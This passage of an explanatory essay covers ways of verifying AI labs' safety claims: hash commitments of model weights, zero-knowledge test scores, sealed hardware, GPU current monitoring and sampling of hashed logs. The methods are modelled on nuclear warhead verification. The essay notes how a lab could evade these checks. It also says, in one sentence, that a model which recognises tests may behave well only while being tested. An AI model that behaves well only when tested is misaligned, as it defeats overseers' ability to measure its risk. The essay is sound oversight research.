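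Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, developed this into a test with neutrons. It never measures the sensitive information, so there is nothing to hide afterwards. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would go:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a missile in active service, where a fake is unlikely. The host presents the other items and claims that they are identical to it.
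2. Both sides agree on a total count, N, that every detector should show at the end. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. They have no electronics to tamper with.
3. The host, working alone, preloads each detector with the *complement* of the expected count, meaning N minus the number of bubbles that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add at that position.
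4. The host brings one preloaded set of detectors for each item, including the reference. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
5. The host exposes the items to the neutron beam, and both sides count the bubbles.

With N set at 1,000 and invented counts for three detectors, the results might look like this:

| Position of the detector | Preload | Added through a genuine item | Total | Added through a fake with a lighter core | Total |
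|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the dense core | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Behind the thin casing | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Beside the object | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A genuine item gives a count of 1,000 at every position, the same result the inspector would get by exposing empty detectors to the full beam with no item in the way, so she learns nothing about the design. The random variation in real counts doesn't reveal anything either, because the sum of two independent random counts of this kind varies in the same way as a single count with the same average, by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) at every position.

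A dishonest host could preload the detectors with the complement of the fake, so that the fake also gave 1,000 everywhere. But the host doesn't know which set the inspector will use with which item. If a set meant for a fake ends up with the genuine reference warhead, the totals will be wrong. With n items, the host's best plan is to fake all of them except the reference and prepare matching preloads. This works only if the one honest preload lands on the reference, or if the inspector overlooks a mismatch, which happens with probability β:

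P(host escapes) ≤ 1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

For ten items and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.19. Three independent rounds, each with fresh preloads, bring it below 0.01. Only an honest host keeps full secrecy, because the mismatched totals that expose a cheating host also reveal part of the pattern the preload was meant to conceal.

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, using seven detectors with a total of about 1,200 bubbles in each. An item identical to the reference gave a flat result, and three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. Chance would produce a deviation as large as the one it gave about once in 77 tests, so an inspector would have wanted to repeat the test.

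*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that a similar comparison can respond to an object's isotopes as well as its shape. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter built from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each big enough to X-ray or take apart. It has no software, and only 15 of its parts carry the raw signal. The counter easily distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. However, the targets were simple plates, the researchers had no plutonium to test, and they left open how to detect a part tampered with before delivery.

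Repeated measurements can also weaken secrecy. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) examines a related scheme in which each measurement gives the inspector a single number. In computer simulations, the researchers reconstructed the layers of a warhead-like sphere from 1,030 such numbers. They left out the foil that the real scheme uses to scramble the signal, so the result doesn't show that an inspector could do the same, but it does show why the two sides should agree on how many measurements an inspector may take.

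Research on such methods has advanced further than political agreement to use them. No country has yet used one to confirm that another has dismantled a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues note that New START, which limited American and Russian deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Commitments and sealed hardware for AI

The warhead test depends on a reference object that both sides trust. Nobody has a reference model that everyone accepts as safe, so an inspector can't compare a new model with one, but she can check whether a lab uses the same model it tested. Checking this would have caught Theranos, which analysed its regulator's samples on other companies' machines.

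The simplest tool for this is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A lab can publish the hash of its model's weights, a step cryptographers call a *commitment*, without revealing anything useful about the weights. If the lab later presents different weights as the same model, their hash will not match the published one.

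*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts refusals of harmful requests. The auditor chooses the test passages only after the lab has committed to the weights, so the lab can't tune the model to those passages. The lab then returns a score and a proof that the committed weights produced it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations on a passage of perhaps 400 words, so an audit of long-running agents would be a much bigger task.

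Proving how a lab trained a model is harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network, and a large language model needs many thousands of steps. Repeating a sample of the steps and comparing the results takes less computation. However, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the same training on different equipment gives slightly different numbers, so a mismatched hash doesn't prove tampering. *OVIG* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accept small numerical differences. Their checks need a margin wide enough to allow for differences in equipment but too narrow to hide a meaningful change.

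Secure hardware offers another way to keep both sides' secrets. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or altering it. The hardware then signs a statement of what it ran. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the lab loads its model into this area, the auditor loads the test, and only the result comes out, to be published in a public register. With the zero-knowledge method, the lab can read the test passages, but here it can't see the auditor's questions, so it can't train its next model to answer them.

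Secure hardware has the same problem as the information barrier, because both sides have to trust a complicated electronic device that the lab usually keeps in its own building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that using such hardware to prove that a lab had deployed the same model it had tested was one to four years away. It left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. *OVIG* calls secure hardware an important but incomplete safeguard, since researchers have found ways to attack it.

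### Measuring what the chips do

A lab could commit honestly to every record of one model and conceal another model. Computing accounts are meant to expose this by comparing the work a lab declares with the work its chips have done.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe doesn't read the chip's data, but the current follows different patterns when the chip is training a model, running one for users or sitting idle. Kimpson trained a monitor only on the patterns of permitted work and set it to flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which undeclared training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

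The result is impressive for a method that needs no examples of cheating, but the experiment used one chip and a very small model. If each chip in a 20,000-chip data centre gave false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would face about 2,300 an hour. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. According to Kimpson, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors make the recordings on their own hardware. The lab could not then corrupt them, but patterns recorded on one chip might not apply to another.

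Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable into and out of a data centre and hashing everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a protected facility check it. The lab could then no longer choose what to record, at least for data that crosses the cables. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far they have only a design.

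| Method | What it could establish | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed training records | That the lab has not changed its records since | Works for small models that classify tables and images (*AIBoMGen* (2026)) |
| Zero-knowledge test scores | That the committed model earned the score | Liang and colleagues have timed the main operations on models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Tests in secure hardware | The same, while hiding the questions from the lab | Close to ready in 2025, with doubts about existing chips |
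| Current monitoring | That a chip does only the work the lab declares | Works on one chip |
| Network taps | That the lab can produce whatever crossed its cables | Design only |
| Joint control of training | That no large run starts unless every party signs | No prototype, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) |

### An inspector opens 300 entries

A lab could keep a log of a million entries, each recording one safety test and its result, and publish a hash of the whole log at the end of the month. It can build this hash in layers by hashing every entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. The lab can later reveal a single entry and prove that it belongs to the published log by supplying about 20 other hashes, while keeping the remaining entries secret.

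An inspector then picks 300 entries at random. The lab opens them, and she checks each one, for instance by repeating the test on the committed model. If 1 percent of the entries are false and she recognises every false one she sees, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

She has read only 0.03 percent of the log, but the log's size hardly matters. The order of events matters because if the lab had known her choices before it published the hash, it could have corrected those 300 entries and left the rest. With a hash of OpenAI's logs for the whole summer, METR and Redwood Research could have chosen for themselves which week to study and known that nobody had edited the logs since the date of the hash.

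The result weakens quickly as false entries become rarer or harder to recognise:

| Share of entries that are false | Share of those that she recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | All | 95 percent |
| 1 percent | Half | 78 percent |
| 0.1 percent | All | 26 percent |
| 1 entry in a million | All | 0.03 percent |

Random sampling is therefore good at exposing habitual falsification but poor at finding a single terrible event. It would almost certainly have missed the three incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. To find such cases, an inspector needs to search the whole log, perhaps with a program that runs inside secure hardware and reports only what it finds.

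The second row of the table matters because a hash proves only that an entry has not changed since the lab published the hash. If an employee entered a false result before then, the false entry will still match its hash. At Theranos, a hash of the machine's raw readings would have exposed the deleted quality checks, but a hash of the tidied records would have made those records look more trustworthy.

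### What a perfect log can leave out

Inspectors can't find unlogged events by sampling a log. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off, logging was off too. Even if the company had committed to its filter log every night, an inspector who checked 300 entries, or all of them, would have found nothing wrong.

She could have found the gap by comparing the log with records kept for another purpose. The contractors' conversations with the models used computing power and probably left payment records. If the filter log had covered far fewer conversations than the servers had handled, someone would have had to explain the difference. An inspector can make the same comparison for a whole lab using its records of computing use. If the committed records describe 6 × 10^25 training operations and the meters show 10^26, the lab has 4 × 10^25 operations to explain. Most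 of these might be failed experiments, but the inspector would know to ask about them.

Cryptography can prove that a model earned its score on a test, but it can't show that the score has anything to do with the risk. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them but not elsewhere, and a complete and accurate log would still show a million good results. The test may also cover the wrong subject, such as well-known poisons when the danger is that the model could help someone grow a virus.

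### Splitting a safety claim into parts

The announcement imagined at the start, that a new model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, contains several smaller claims, some of them factual ones that these methods could settle without exposing the model. A hash can identify which model the lab tested. Secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof can show which test the lab ran and what the model scored. Meters could roughly measure how much computing went into training, though nobody has yet shown that such metering works for a whole data centre.

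Hashes would also help with internal models that engineers keep changing. If a lab published a new hash each time it started using a changed version, outsiders could see that the model tested in January was no longer the one in use in March. They would not learn what had changed, and many of the updates might be trivial, but regulators would know that the January result needed another look.

Other parts of the claim require human judgment. Someone has to decide how much help is "meaningful", whether the questions resemble what a novice would ask, and whether the model performed as well as it could. Someone also has to notice when a test is missing, which usually takes knowledge of how the lab works. Embedded evaluators are better placed to do this than any meter.

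Dividing the work this way would reduce what each person has to see. A biologist assessing the questions needs to read them, and probably some of the model's answers, but she doesn't need the weights or the training methods. Safe Superintelligence could let her into one room with the test and keep the rest of its research closed. The hash and the sealed hardware would show that the answers came from the model its staff were using.
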